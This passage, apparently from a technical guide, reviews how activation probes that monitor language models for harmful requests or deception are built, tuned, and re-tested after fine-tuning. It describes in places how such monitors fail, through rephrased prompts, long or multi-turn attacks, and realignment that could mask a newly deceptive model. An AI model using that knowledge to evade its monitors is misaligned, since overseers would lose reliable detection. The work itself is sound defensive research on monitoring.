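Regularisation matters because activations have so many dimensions. In d dimensions, a linear rule can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points line up in an unusual way. With 4,096 dimensions and 500 examples, a probe could fit random labels perfectly, and without regularisation its weights would keep growing. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probe works. If one class is much larger than the other, the operator can give each example in the smaller class more weight in the loss, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did.

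### When attention and polynomial probes are worth using

An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. It has two learned vectors, q for importance and v for the property itself, and its score is

s = Σ_j a_j(v·x_j), with a_j = e^(q·x_j) / Σ_k e^(q·x_k)

where x_j is the activation at token j. If q is zero, every token counts equally and the probe becomes an ordinary mean probe. An attention probe can help when the important tokens are few and their position varies.

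Attention probes often improve only slightly on simpler probes. On high-stakes requests, McKenzie and colleagues found an attention probe only slightly better than a mean probe, and the mean probe did best with the smallest training sets. Kramár and colleagues tested their probe designs on 12 public classification tasks with a Gemma model. The median AUROC was 0.975 for their attention probe and 0.944 for logistic regression, whose results they took from an earlier study. Their own linear probe reached only 0.814, which they attribute to training settings chosen for larger probes. A comparison with that probe alone would have greatly overstated the benefit of attention, so an operator should tune the linear probe properly before deciding that a more complex one is needed.

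A polynomial probe adds products of activation values to the linear score. For a pooled activation z, the first three terms are

s = w₀ + w·z + zᵀWz

The products let it detect combinations that a linear probe cannot. For example, no straight line separates the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), but the product of the two coordinates is positive for the first pair and negative for the second.

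The matrix W would need 16.8 million weights for an activation of 4,096 numbers. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reduced this to about 262,000 by building W from 64 learned directions. They trained the terms one at a time, starting with an ordinary linear probe. An operator can therefore stop after the linear term when it gives a high-confidence prediction, and calculate the other terms only when it doesn't.

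The experiments tested polynomials with terms up to the fifth order on WildGuardMix, a dataset with 86,800 training prompts, many of them written to mislead safety systems. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for the layer that did best on validation data.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 88.03 | 88.86 | 0.83 |
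| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 85.53 | 85.57 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.37 | 86.70 | 88.05 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 83.24 | 84.48 | 1.24 |

The linear probe lost 10 to 12 points between validation and test, so the test prompts were evidently harder than the held-out training prompts. The polynomial probe's extra terms gained at most 1.35 points, which recovered little of that drop. Oldfield and colleagues report larger gains, of up to 10%, for particular categories of harm on some models. They did not test small training sets, where they expect the more flexible probes to need stronger regularisation.

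An operator with thousands of labelled examples can reasonably try a polynomial probe if a well-tuned linear probe has stopped improving. With fewer examples, improving the training data would probably help more.

### Setting the threshold and testing longer inputs

Kramár and colleagues built their monitor to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained it mostly on short prompts, including 1,928 attacks, but tested it on different kinds of input, including long prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attack prompts, the researchers placed a harmful request before, after or within the code. The ordinary harmless traffic also differed, with prompts unrelated to coding in the validation set and coding prompts in the test set.

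They chose the threshold τ that gave the lowest weighted average of the error rates eᵢ on the validation sets:

L(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ(τ) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weight was 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

The table shows the results at the chosen thresholds. The last column uses the same weights on the test sets.

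| Method | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, maximum at test time | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 21.93% |
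| Attention probe, best 10-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash given a detection prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

The mean probe missed almost every long attack. Learned attention did only slightly better, because its weights still spread over hundreds of thousands of tokens. The maximum caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. The moving average that worked at Anthropic also produced too many false alarms here. With α at 0.5, three-quarters of its weight falls on the two most recent tokens, so a few high scores in a row can raise an alarm.

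The researchers preferred to fix this by applying attention within each window of 10 tokens and taking the highest result. The change reduced the share of long attacks that the probe missed from 87.9% to 3.0% without any long training prompts. Training on long prompts worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much, because the activations didn't fit in the accelerators' memory.

A search using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, also produced new probe designs, the best of which had a weighted error of 2.53%. Because the search used some long prompts to score candidates, this result is weaker evidence that a probe can generalise from short prompts alone.

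None of these remedies reliably caught attacks spread over several turns. The window probe missed about a quarter of them, and the version trained on long prompts missed 29%. The differences between the best probes were small enough that they could have come from different random starting points.

The threshold also had a large effect. When setting it, the researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised the weight to 5 because the probes were missing too many. For the window design, this change cut the share of long attacks missed from 10.0% to 3.0% and the share of multi-turn attacks missed from 39.4% to 26.3%, but raised false alarms on ordinary short prompts from 0.2% to 0.7%. An operator who copies a published probe design should therefore choose new weights that suit the service's harms and reviewing capacity.

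Sending the roughly 8% of prompts with the least certain probe predictions to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Gemini alone. The confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only text

A successful probe may be detecting something that is obvious from the words. To check this, the operator trains a second classifier on the same examples without giving it any activations. A common choice represents each text by its TF-IDF values and applies logistic regression. The basic TF-IDF value of a word in a text is

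(number of times the word occurs) × ln(N / n_w)

where N is the number of texts and n_w is the number that contain the word. Words that occur in nearly every text get little weight. Some versions also count pairs of adjacent words.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it does better than both a text classifier and always predicting the more common class. It calculates how much the activations add by subtracting the higher of those two baseline scores from the probe's best score.

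The difference in performance between a probe and a text classifier varies by target. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a small difference for detecting sycophantic answers, which tell users what they want to hear. On a Gemma model, the text classifier had AUROCs of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, 0.01 to 0.03 below the probe. On a Llama model, the difference was 0.03 to 0.08.

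For sentiment, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.97 for a probe transferred from another model and 0.83 for the text classifier. Word counts handle phrases such as "not bad" poorly because the meaning depends on how the words combine. The two methods need comparable training data, since the same paper's text classifier for toxic language had an AUROC of 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but 0.836 with 500.

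A probe's performance can also depend on when it is applied. *Why2Speak* tested probes that predict whether a model will decide to intervene. They did only modestly better than a classifier given the prompt when applied before the model reasoned about the decision, but substantially better when applied afterwards. This suggests that much of the information about the decision appeared during the reasoning.

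An operator who only wants to detect harmful requests may prefer a text classifier if it matches the probe's accuracy, since it needs no access to activations and does not depend on the model's version. But the comparison should include unfamiliar inputs, because two classifiers that are equally accurate on familiar data may fail in different ways on other data.

### Phrasing and trigger words

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that probes for malicious requests mostly detect superficial patterns. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the final layer of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. These classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on such examples, usually above 95%.

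The probes did much worse on other datasets. The researchers trained them on harmless prompts from the Alpaca dataset and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, then tested them on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful prompts. Across seven models, the probes caught between 0% and 43.4% of the harmful prompts in these tests. They also wrongly flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless prompts in the Dolly dataset.

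To find out what the probes were detecting, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in the training datasets' malicious prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased harmless versions of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. In a separate test on harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the questions.

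The rewriting experiments are strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing. The comparison with word counts is weaker evidence, because both methods were close to perfect on easy data and the researchers did not report how the word-count classifier did on the unfamiliar datasets. They also measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, so a recall near zero could mean either that the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones or that all its scores have shifted, in which case a new threshold would help.

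Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, but their experiments can't show whether the fault lies in probing or in the training data. They found similar failures with probes on early, middle and late layers, and with a small neural network in place of a linear classifier. But they trained all of these probes on datasets in which the harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources. Alpaca is mostly instructions and ForbiddenQuestions is questions, so a probe could tell them apart by sentence form.

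The models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly when the researchers asked them directly whether each prompt was safe. This shows that the models could recognise the harm when asked, but not that the activations the probes read contained the same information.

### Better contrasts and harder tests

The high-stakes probes offer some evidence that better training data helps. McKenzie and colleagues filtered out many giveaway words and tested their probes on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and requests involving software tools. The average AUROC was above 0.91. At a 1% false positive rate, however, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may partly have learned patterns specific to its labels, although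 human reviewers largely agreed with them.

Adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe will operate noticeably raised its AUROC, and with more of them the probe outperformed a prompted Llama 3.3 70B. Synthetic examples still helped when 256 real ones were available. The comparison with language-model monitors favours the probe, because McKenzie and colleagues did not fine-tune those monitors on the same examples.

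A harder test set can also change how well a probe appears to work. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, and they clearly did better than a classifier based on words. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also didn't work on another, so an operator needs harmless examples from the service itself to set the threshold and measure the false positive rate.

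## Checking and repairing a probe after fine-tuning

When fine-tuning makes a frozen probe unreliable, the model often still contains the information the probe used. In that case, the operator can repair the probe instead of starting again. The right repair depends on whether fine-tuning has changed the direction that represents the property or only shifted the scores up or down overall.

### How a property can stay readable while a frozen probe fails

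Suppose a model's activations hold two numbers. The first depends on a prompt's length and the second on whether the prompt is harmful. A probe that reads only the second number, with w = (0, 1) and b = 0, classifies the four prompts below correctly. Fine-tuning then rotates every activation by an angle θ:

(x₁, x₂) → (x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ, x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ)

The table shows the effect of a 30° rotation.

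| Prompt | Activation before | Frozen probe before | Activation after | Frozen probe after | Refitted probe after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, harmful | (3, 1) | 1 | (2.10, 2.37) | 2.37 | 1 |
| Short, harmful | (−3, 1) | 1 | (−3.10, −0.63) | −0.63 | 1 |
| Long, harmless | (3, −1) | −1 | (3.10, 0.63) | 0.63 | −1 |
| Short, harmless | (−3, −1) | −1 | (−2.10, −2.37) | −2.37 | −1 |

The frozen probe now misses the short harmful prompt and flags the long harmless one, and its AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75. A probe refitted to the new activations, with w = (−0.5, 0.87), makes no mistakes. The fine-tuned model therefore represents harm as clearly as before, but along a different direction from the old probe's.

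The frozen probe's score has become x₁ sin θ + x₂ cos θ. The harm signal has shrunk to 87% of its original size, and the score now includes half of the length signal. This added length term causes the errors because length varies so much in this example. If x₁ had ranged only from −1 to 1, the same rotation would have caused no errors, so the angle alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a probe loses. CKA, a common measure of similarity between two sets of activations, is unaffected by rotation and would not detect this failure.

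Fine-tuning can also shift all the activations by the same amount. If this shift raised every score by 2, the AUROC would stay at 1, but both harmless prompts would score 1 and set off alarms. Raising the threshold by 2 would correct this, whereas no change of threshold can correct the rotation.

### How often frozen probes go stale

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured staleness on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B. The probes had four targets:

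- harmful requests
- personal information in a text
- high-stakes requests, written from synthetic templates
- "refusal-compliance", which separates unsafe prompts from safe prompts that resemble them

Duan trained five linear probes for each target at each of six layers, using the original models' activations. Each of the five was trained on a different random 85% of the training data. Duan then froze the probes and ran the same test prompts through updated versions of the models.

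Five of the 12 updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs. Three were LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on safety data, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Another three merged those adapters permanently into the weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter, trained on safety data on top of a quantised model.

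Two models, four targets, 12 updates, six layers and five probes make 2,880 combinations, which Duan calls cells. Three of the quantised versions did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 cells.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Cells where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | Cells where AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
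| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised cells had a large drop, compared with more than 35% for each kind of fine-tuning. Merging an adapter made almost no difference, so the damage came from the change in the weights, not from how the operator served the model.

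The number of cells makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The five probes in each group share most of their training data, and merged and unmerged adapters failed in nearly identical cells. The main results for fine-tuning come from only eight training runs, four on each model. However, Duan also trained more safety adapters from different random starting points, and the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024 between them.

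The higher rate for QLoRA is also hard to interpret because its one adapter was trained on safety data, while the LoRA average covers three kinds of data. Some of the difference could come from the data rather than the quantised base.

The results varied even more by target.

| Target | AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Median change in recall at 5% false positives | Cells where AUROC fell by at least 0.05 |
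|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% |

A third of the cells behind each row are quantised models, which hardly changed, so these rates understate the effect of fine-tuning. Quantisation accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops in the whole study, so at least 344 of the 360 large drops for personal information followed fine-tuning. That is at least 82% of the fine-tuned cells for that target, compared with at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

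Duan suggests two reasons why the probes for personal information were so fragile. Whether a text contains a phone number is a fine detail, which a model may represent in directions that fine-tuning easily shifts. Some of the adapters were also trained to make the models treat personal information differently, which probably changed the activations the probes read. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

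### What a small fall in AUROC can hide

The probes for high-stakes requests lost a median of just 0.014 AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points. An operator who re-tested only AUROC might have kept using them. Gao found a similar gap when testing alarm policies.

Personal information is an exception. The probes for it lost less recall at a 1% false positive rate than at 5%, probably because they had little to lose at the stricter limit. If the scores in each class were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.848 would correspond to a recall of only about 19% at the 1% rate.

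The recall figures are rough because the test sets were small. Each target had at most 1,000 examples, half of them harmless, and Duan kept 30% for testing. With about 150 harmless test cases, a 1% false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so a single unusual prompt can move the threshold. Refusal-compliance had about half as many harmless cases, so it allows no false alarms. Its median recall loss of 3.3 points means missing about two more of roughly 60 unsafe prompts. The figures are good evidence that recall can fall much further than AUROC, but they are a poor guide to how far it will fall for a particular monitor.

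Recall at a fixed false positive rate also assumes that the operator sets a new threshold for each version of the model. An operator who keeps the old threshold may see a different recall and many more false alarms.

### Probes that survived a larger change

Tsatsos's *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports a more encouraging result after more extensive training. The study used four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each had two successors, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base on about 800,000 examples.

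The probes detected unsafe requests and were trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt absent from its training data.

Tsatsos also calculated each model's safety direction, the mean activation on unsafe prompts minus the mean on safe ones. This direction rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors. Yet the frozen probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. The angle had no clear relation to the change in AUROC.

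A short calculation shows why a rotation of this size need not be serious. Let d′ be the distance between the two classes' mean scores, divided by the spread of scores within a class. If both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the activations in each class also spread equally in all directions, rotating them by θ leaves the spread of the scores unchanged and reduces d′ to d′ cos θ. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.90, a 30° rotation reduces d′ from 1.81 to 1.57 and AUROC to 0.87. The four-prompt example lost much more because its activations spread widely in one direction.

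The probes on the reasoning models kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a newly trained probe achieved, slightly more than the 82% to 86% this formula predicts. Some of the rotation may have been into directions that don't affect the probe's output. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it comes from four models.

The changes in AUROC were small partly because the successors separated safe from unsafe prompts better than the base models did, which made up for some of the loss from rotation. A new probe trained on the successor beat the frozen one by 0.006 to 0.033 on XSTest. On OR-Bench, a new probe would have added about 0.06 for two of the four chat models. A frozen probe that does as well on the successor as it did on the base model may therefore still be worse than a retrained one.

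The old threshold also did worse than you would expect from the AUROC. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the reasoning models.

### Why the two studies differ

The two studies agree where they overlap. Duan's refusal-compliance probes also used XSTest, and they were the most stable of the four. An operator whose probe detects something else, such as personal information, shouldn't assume that it will be as stable.

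The fine-tuning data differed too. Duan's safety and privacy adapters were trained on the subjects that some of the probes monitored, while the successor models in the other study had broader training. The small adapters damaged the probes more than training on 800,000 reasoning examples did, so the amount of training is evidently a poor guide to how much damage to expect.

Layer choice probably matters less. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, including early ones, while Tsatsos used the layer that performed best on the base model. But when Tsatsos applied a difference-of-means classifier at every layer, the largest loss was 0.030.

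The probes also read activations at different positions. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, which is normally part of the template around the user's text. Tsatsos used no template and averaged activations over the last eight tokens of the prompt itself.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that this choice can matter a great deal. The study compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their fully trained versions, mainly on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Probes that read the text itself lost an average of at most 0.15 in d′ when moved between versions. Probes at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, lost an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. A fall in d′ from 3 to 1 lowers the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.76.

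Laubrock saw the same pattern after fine-tuning one of the base models with rank-16 LoRA adapters on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of authorship. On newspaper texts, d′ at the last position fell by 2.09 in the upper layers, compared with 0.22 after training on the conversations alone. The loss on the text itself was almost zero. Probes retrained at the last position, about two-thirds of the way through the network, worked nearly as well as on the original model, so the information was still present but had moved.

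Position can't be the whole explanation, because Duan's XSTest probes also read the last token and stayed accurate. In a small comparison of 12 cells, Duan's probes on the model's reply lost 0.082 of AUROC, more than the 0.030 lost by probes on the prompt. Many of Laubrock's probes on the text were so accurate that small losses would not show up in the measure, and the probes detected authorship, which is not a safety target. The results are still a good reason to test a probe at several positions before relying on the last token.

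All three studies are single-author preprints, and the largest model in any of them has 32 billion parameters. They show that staleness is common in some settings and negligible in others, but an operator can't use them to predict which to expect on a much larger model.

### Re-testing the probe

The operator should therefore re-test every probe after fine-tuning, and at least spot-check it after quantisation. Re-testing takes little work when the target is a property of the prompt, because the labels on the old test prompts still hold. The operator only has to run those prompts through the new version of the model and score the activations. If the target is something the model does, such as complying with a request, someone has to label the new version's behaviour.

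The re-test should measure the AUROC, the recall at the intended false positive rate, and the false positive rate at the old threshold. If only the last has changed, a new threshold may be enough.

Some differences between two runs come from rounding rather than fine-tuning, because computers round numbers differently depending on how many prompts they process together and how many bits they use for each number. *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, another single-author preprint, by Khatri, measured the effect on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Changing these settings reversed 0.076% of individual verdicts for probes that read the end of the prompt and 2.8% for probes that read the twentieth generated token.

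Most of the reversals on generated text happened because rounding changed what the model wrote. Where the logged tokens matched, at most 0.15% of verdicts changed, compared with 12.9% where they differed. The operator can isolate the effect of fine-tuning on a probe that reads replies by feeding the same stored replies to both the original and fine-tuned models. The operator still needs a separate test on new replies, because the stored ones don't show how the fine-tuned model behaves.

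Rounding changed AUROC by at most 0.05 percentage points on average, or 0.0005 on the scale used here, and recall at a 1% false positive rate by at most 0.34 points. A larger change after fine-tuning is unlikely to come from rounding alone, though Khatri tested only sentiment and spam, where most cases are easy. The sampling error from using a limited number of test prompts is much larger, at about 0.013 by a standard approximation for 150 cases in each class and an AUROC near 0.95. Testing both versions on the same prompts makes the error in their difference smaller than this, but usually still larger than the effect of rounding.

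An operator with many probes may want to test the most vulnerable first. Duan trained models to predict the change in a probe's AUROC from information available before the update, such as the target, the layer, the type of update and the distance between the class means. The predictions ranked cells better than simple averages of past results, even for types of update missing from their training data (a rank correlation of 0.72 compared with 0.58). For an unseen language model, the advantage nearly disappeared (0.67 compared with 0.64). An operator can use the ranking to help decide the order of re-testing, but still needs to run the tests.

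### Realigning, recalibrating and retraining

If the AUROC has fallen, the operator can try to translate the new activations back into the old coordinates. This requires running both versions on the same prompts, but no labels. Let xᵢ be the old version's activation on prompt i and x′ᵢ the new version's. A linear map from new to old consists of a matrix A and a constant vector c. Least squares chooses them to minimise

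Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − (Ax′ᵢ + c)‖² + λ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The frozen probe then scores each new activation as w·(Ax′ + c) + b. In the four-prompt example, A would be a rotation by −30° and c would be zero, and the original scores would return exactly.

The λ term is a regularisation penalty, as in logistic regression. When each activation has 3,584 numbers, a fit to fewer than 3,584 prompts has no unique solution without this penalty.

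This objective produces the same scores as a new linear probe trained, with the same penalty, to predict the old probe's scores from the new version's activations. The labels effectively come from the old model and its probe, so the realigned probe inherits their errors.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, 54 for each target, and fitted the maps on prompts separate from the test set. AUROC had fallen enough to need repair in 111 cells, and realignment recovered at least half of the loss in all of them. That was a lenient test for success, but typical results were much better. For personal information, the median AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, after losses of 0.13 to 0.15. For harmful requests, it returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes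 much worse, so the improvement depended on matching each prompt's two activations.

These results are for AUROC, so the operator still has to check recall at a strict threshold. The operator also has to reset the threshold after realignment, because the penalty tends to pull the scores towards their average.

Setting a new threshold requires only the probe's scores on harmless examples run through the fine-tuned model. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* gives an example of what a new threshold alone can achieve.

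In this 2026 paper, researchers trained a probe on 400 prompts and applied it to a version of the model that fine-tuning had compromised. Resetting the threshold with 100 harmless prompts raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts, from 0.602 to 0.713. The probe still made many errors, so resetting the threshold does not replace checking how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones.

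The last step is to retrain the probe on the new version's activations. In the 42 cells where Duan tried this, it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If the target is a property of the prompt, an operator who has kept the original labelled prompts may prefer to go straight to retraining, because it needs no new labels and doesn't copy the old probe's mistakes. Realignment is more useful when the labelled data is unavailable, for example because another organisation supplied the probe.

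Retraining a probe can't recover information that the model no longer represents in a linear form. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a frozen probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while the model underwent reinforcement learning on coding tasks. When probes were refitted at each checkpoint, performance still fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss. This drop is also a reason to re-test probes after reinforcement learning. Tsatsos had found almost no change in the activations of three or more models trained that way, but the run was preliminary and its checkpoints had barely changed from their base models.

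### Probes built on anchors

A different approach is to train the probe from the start on measurements that a rotation doesn't change. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. For an input x and an anchor aᵢ, the measurement is

rᵢ(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(aᵢ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aᵢ)‖) )

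where g joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. With 300 anchors, the probe receives 300 angles, whatever the size of the model. After an update, the operator runs the anchors through the new version and keeps the probe unchanged.

In the four-prompt example, the angle between the two long prompts is 36.9° before and after the rotation. The angles would stay the same even if each layer rotated by a different amount. They would change if fine-tuning shifted or stretched the activations, so the method doesn't protect against every kind of drift.

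Bakker and Louizos mainly tested a harder problem, moving a probe between separately trained models. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded chance. In a test of detecting unsafe replies, AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864 on one dataset and from 0.875 to 0.836 on another. Recall at a 10% false positive rate fell more.

Some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes for predicting whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of about 0.52 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.785. The information was present in GPT-OSS 20B but represented differently. Even with anchors, a transferred probe therefore still needs to be tested on the new model.

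Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's experiment by fine-tuning two Qwen models on refusal data with LoRA and QLoRA. The anchored probes held up better than standard ones. But the target again came from XSTest, where standard probes had degraded little in Duan's study, so the test gives little evidence about how anchored probes would perform on fragile targets such as personal information.

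### When the behaviour itself has changed

Realignment assumes that fine-tuning has changed how the model represents a property, but not the property itself. This is reasonable for properties of a fixed prompt, such as whether it contains a phone number, because fine-tuning does not change the prompt. All four of Duan's targets had labels that depended only on the prompt. Even the refusal-compliance labels were based on whether the prompt was safe, not on whether the model refused it. The 111 successful repairs therefore provide no evidence about targets that depend on the model's own behaviour.

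For those targets, realignment could hide the change the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose a deception probe scores every reply from the original model at −1, and fine-tuning then makes the model deceptive, which raises the scores to 1. A map fitted to pairs of old and new activations learns to turn the new ones back into the old ones. The realigned probe would then score the deceptive replies at about −1 again, and a better-fitting map would hide more of the change.

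Anchors may have a similar weakness. If fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour on the anchors and on new inputs in the same way, the angles between them could stay nearly the same.

Keeping the probe frozen is also risky. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) warns that a frozen probe's score can fall during fine-tuning while the unwanted behaviour persists. A low score after fine-tuning could mean the model is behaving well or the probe has stopped working.

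An operator who monitors behaviour should record the frozen probe's scores before fitting any map, and compare the two versions' replies on the prompts where the scores moved most. The operator should exclude prompts on which the behaviour changed from the data used to fit the map. The final test needs labelled examples of what the new version does, including enough bad behaviour to measure recall. If the new version produces too little bad behaviour, the operator can measure the repaired probe's false alarms but can't show that it would catch the behaviour.

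## Tracking change with representation statistics

Most representation statistics need no labels, so they can reveal a change that nobody trained a probe to detect. But large changes are often harmless, and some common statistics barely change when fine-tuning erases the information a monitor needs.

### What the common measures detect

The four prompts from the rotation example show how the measures differ. Before fine-tuning, the harmful prompts had activations of (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and the harmless ones had (3, −1) and (−3, −1). The probe used only the second number. The table compares the 30° rotation with two other possible effects of fine-tuning. One adds 2 to the second number of every activation. The other sets that number to zero, which erases the difference between harmful and harmless prompts.

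| Effect of fine-tuning | Length of mean shift | Average cosine similarity | Same, after centring | CKA | Frozen probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 30° | 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1 | AUROC falls to 0.75 |
| Second number rises by 2 | 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 | AUROC stays at 1, but every prompt raises an alarm |
| Second number becomes 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | AUROC falls to 0.5 |

The **mean-shift norm** is the length of the mean shift Δ. It detects movement that most prompts share and misses movements that cancel out. The rotation leaves it at zero because the four activations average to (0, 0) before and after.

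In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, the frozen probe's average score fell on both harmful and harmless replies because their representations shifted together, but the two classes were still separable. The projection w·Δ would have been clearly negative, giving an operator reason to check the threshold.

**Cosine similarity.** This compares the direction of each prompt's activation before and after fine-tuning:

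cos(x, x′) = x·x′ / (‖x‖ ‖x′‖)

It detects the rotation but would stay at 1 if fine-tuning doubled the length of every activation. It can also stay near 1 when all activations share a large constant component, even if everything else about them changes. Subtracting each version's average activation first (centring) removes that component but also hides a uniform shift, as the second row shows. The same formula can compare sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw activations.

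**Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** CKA compares the relationships between prompts. Let K be the table of dot products between every pair of centred activations in the original model, and L the same table for the fine-tuned model. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

Rotating the activations doesn't change their dot products, so K equals L and CKA is exactly 1, even though the frozen probe has started to make mistakes. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses CKA alongside centred cosine similarity for this reason. If training on noisy data had only rotated the activations, CKA would have stayed near 1 no matter how far the cosine similarity fell.

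The last row of the table shows a more serious weakness. CKA falls by only 0.006, although even a new probe could not separate harmful from harmless prompts. CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, and most of the variation here comes from prompt length, which didn't change.

### CKA with too few prompts

CKA can also be close to 1 when two sets of activations have nothing in common. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, a study of how to tell whether one language model derives from another, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each with 200 samples in 8,192 dimensions. The CKA between them was 0.976.

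This happens because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles. The dot product of a sample with itself is then much larger than its dot product with any other sample, so the diagonals dominate both K and L and make the two tables look alike. For n samples of unrelated normal data in d dimensions, CKA is about

d / (d + n)

which is 8,192 / 8,392 = 0.976 here. Bringing it below 0.1 would take more than 73,000 samples.

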